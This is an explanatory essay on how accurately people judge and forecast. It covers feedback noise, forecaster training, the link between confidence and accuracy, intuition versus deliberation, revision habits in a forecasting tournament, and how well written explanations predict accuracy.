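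Even prompt, accurate feedback is noisy when each outcome is a single hit or miss. Suppose a player makes 80% of free throws when well balanced and 60% otherwise. An observer who recorded every shot would need about 80 shots of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Few spectators keep count. Watching alone may not be enough either, since professional players forecast free throws better than coaches and journalists who watched about as much basketball.

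### Learning from outcomes and learning which cues matter

That noise may be why Karelaia and Hogarth found no clear benefit from telling judges each outcome, but some benefit from explaining how the cues related to the outcome. Many of the tasks they analyzed were short laboratory exercises, so the finding doesn't rule out learning from outcomes over years of practice.

The cues that experienced judges use can be identified and taught to others, as work with nurses in neonatal intensive care shows. Some of these nurses could detect a dangerous infection in a baby before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by going through specific cases with them. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital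 and used them to build a training programme. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely but don't say how much it improved detection.

A randomised experiment estimated the effect of training, though on a different kind of forecast. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date, and could revise them until the question closed, typically after about three months. The organisers randomly assigned about half of the volunteers to an hour of training in using base rates, combining sources and updating forecasts.

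An hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10% in each of the four seasons, a good result for so little instruction. Both trained and untrained forecasters could see their own scores and rankings, so the gain came from adding instruction to that feedback. However, these forecasters were reading the news instead of watching a person for a few seconds, and the training taught general methods rather than the cues for one task.

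Studies of triage training often provide limited evidence about the training itself. *Enhancing triage accuracy* (2024) compared a standard triage system with nurses who had taken courses and undergone daily audits. Separating the effect of the training from the nurses' existing skill would require a comparison with untrained nurses.

### How far to trust confidence

As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as certain about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

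Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, whatever its quality. Several weak cues that repeat one another can make a judge very sure. This may explain why people became more confident about who had won an election, but no more accurate, when they heard the candidates as well as saw them.

In other studies, confidence did predict accuracy. Experienced sports viewers made better forecasts when they felt confident, and the nurses in Cameron's study beat a simple score only when they felt certain. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people know their limits better in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for errors.

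Certainty is common at triage, however. In *Triage nurse prediction of hospital admission*, nurses forecast whether the hospital would admit each of 1,139 adults who walked in, and reported being extremely confident about half the time. They were right about 82% of the patients (sensitivity 75.6%, specificity 84.5%), compared with 75% for always saying "no". If nurses like these could overrule a model whenever they felt extremely confident, they could do so for about half of their patients. Before allowing this, a hospital would want to score the extremely confident forecasts separately, and to do so for each nurse, because one may say "extremely confident" far more readily than another.

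### Going with the gut

Researchers often credit accurate first impressions to fast, intuitive thinking, as Vinokic, Begrich and colleagues (2025) note in *The Underlying Cognitive Processes of Thin Slices Judgments on Teaching Quality*. If so, stopping to reason could make judgments less accurate. In research on what people can tell by looking at each other, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Snap-Judgment Science*, participants told to think carefully did no better than chance.

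A much larger experiment found no such effect. In *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate* (2026), 380 users of a quiz app watched short videos in which strangers introduced themselves, then answered questions about each stranger's habits, attitudes and knowledge. Before each round, the app told them, at random, to decide either "from the gut" or "with the head". Users answered 2.3 seconds faster when told to use their gut, so the instruction changed what they did, but their accuracy was practically identical under both instructions. The 95% interval, based on 21,739 judgements, rules out a difference of more than about two percentage points either way.

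Faster answers were more often correct in both conditions, probably because easy questions are quick to answer. Without randomly assigned instructions, that pattern could easily have been mistaken for evidence that intuition works better. Most users still preferred to rely on intuition, which saved them time.

For other tasks, careful thought may help. PsyPost's *When it comes to empathy, don't always trust your gut* (2016) reports research by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues suggesting that systematic thinking works better than intuition for inferring what someone else is feeling. All of these studies concern a person's present state or characteristics, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts. Scoring a lesson on six specific items, as RATE's raters did, is also a much stronger form of deliberation than two extra seconds of thought, and it seems to have helped.

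### Are some people better judges?

In the study by Carney and colleagues, women judged strangers slightly more accurately than men, with average accuracy correlations of .26 and .22. This difference corresponds to a correlation of .15 between gender and accuracy. If accuracy is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time. The advantage was clearest for openness, weaker for negative mood and intelligence, and not significant for extraversion.

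Even that small advantage doesn't appear in every task. PsyPost's *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* describes a study in which neither gender nor empathy made someone a better judge of intelligence. The good judges relied on valid cues, namely how clearly people spoke, what they said and the vocabulary they used. Empathy in general also differs from skill at reading emotions. In the research on workgroups, people who were good at detecting emotions were also better at telling which groups were working effectively.

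Individual skill is much easier to see when people make many forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues repeatedly split the tournament's questions into two random halves, and forecasters' accuracy on one half correlated at .75 with their accuracy on the other. Scores on tests of abstract and numerical reasoning also predicted accuracy, but political knowledge added no predictive power once the researchers accounted for reasoning and revision habits.

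### Frequent, small revisions

The tournament's accurate forecasters also revised their forecasts in a distinctive way. Atanasov and colleagues measured how often people changed a forecast and how far they moved it. Someone who goes from 25% to 45% and then to 9% has moved 20 and 36 points, an average of 28. The 515 forecasters averaged 20 points. The researchers divided people at the median on both measures and scored each group on questions they had not used to form the groups.

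| Revisions | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2 instead of the usual 0 to 1. Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions were better calibrated, but their main advantage was in resolution, which is the ability to tell which events will happen. Resolution accounted for about 85% of the gap between the best and worst groups.

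Making smaller revisions does not necessarily make a forecaster more accurate. Say Ann and Ben each forecast an event three times at equal intervals, and the event happens. Ann forecasts 70%, 80% and 90%, while Ben forecasts 30%, 90% and 90%. Ann's average Brier score is 0.05 and Ben's is 0.17, where lower is better. Ann's revisions are small because her first forecast was good. If Ben had moved only 10 points at a time, to 40% and then 50%, his score would have been 0.37.

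The tournament data fit this explanation. People who made small revisions were already more accurate in their first forecasts. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, Brier scores got up to 4% worse. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by about 0.3%, so most people had, if anything, revised slightly too little.

The case that frequent revision helps is stronger. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others but ended up much more accurate, as one would expect if they were picking up useful news. But they also logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. Nobody randomly assigned people to revise often, so the benefit may come from following events closely rather than from revising itself. Re-entering the same forecast, which also takes effort, was associated with slightly lower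 accuracy.

The training experiment comes closer to a causal test. Trained forecasters' revisions were 12% smaller on average, and Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller revisions account for 29% of training's effect on accuracy (interval 9% to 55%). However, the experiment randomised training, not the size of revisions. Learning to start from a base rate could have improved people's first forecasts. Those forecasts would then have needed less revision, so revisions could have become smaller without contributing to accuracy.

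Small revisions may also suit forecasts of slow-moving world events better than forecasts of sport, as Atanasov and colleagues acknowledge. After the opening goal in a football match, a revision of 10 percentage points can be far too small.

### Judging a forecast by its explanation

Someone who hears a single forecast from a stranger has no revisions or track record to go by, but may have the stranger's reasons. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such reasons reveal about accuracy, using explanations from the same tournament. Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness, and the average rating of an explanation correlated at only .07 with the accuracy of the forecast.

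Readers rewarded length. The square root of the word count correlated at .62 with their ratings and was practically unrelated to accuracy. They gave almost no weight to signs of extreme confidence, which was the strongest marker of a worse forecast once the researchers had accounted for the other features of the text. (Strong wording was not always a bad sign, since a separate marker called "Inevitable or Impossible" went with slightly better forecasts.)

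Karvetski and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model since surpassed by newer ones, check each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, then fitted a formula to predict accuracy from the results. On the explanations that readers had rated, the formula's score correlated at .23 with accuracy. Comparing this with the readers' ratings is somewhat unfair to the readers, because they were asked how useful an explanation was, while the formula was fitted to predict accuracy. They also saw only the explanation, whereas the model saw the forecast too and could detect mismatches between them.

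The readers' poor performance may also be atypical. In a second study with different questions and raters, helpfulness ratings correlated with accuracy at .19, slightly higher than the formula's .16.

All of these correlations look small partly because one outcome says little about the quality of one forecast. Karvetski and colleagues compared several signs of a good forecaster across successive seasons of the tournament:

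| Sign | Correlation with accuracy of one forecast | Correlation with a forecaster's accuracy over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
| Smaller revisions | .13 | .57 |
| Score for written explanations | .16 | .55 |
| More forecasts per question | .09 | .52 |
| Longer explanations | .03 | .30 |

The seasonal figures partly reflect participation, because the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered. Past accuracy is still the best guide to how good a forecaster is, although it helps little in judging any one forecast. Explanation scores are mainly useful for spotting weak forecasts. Average accuracy rose steeply across the lowest-scoring third of explanations and hardly at all above that, so a well-reasoned explanation is only modest evidence that its forecast is better than average.
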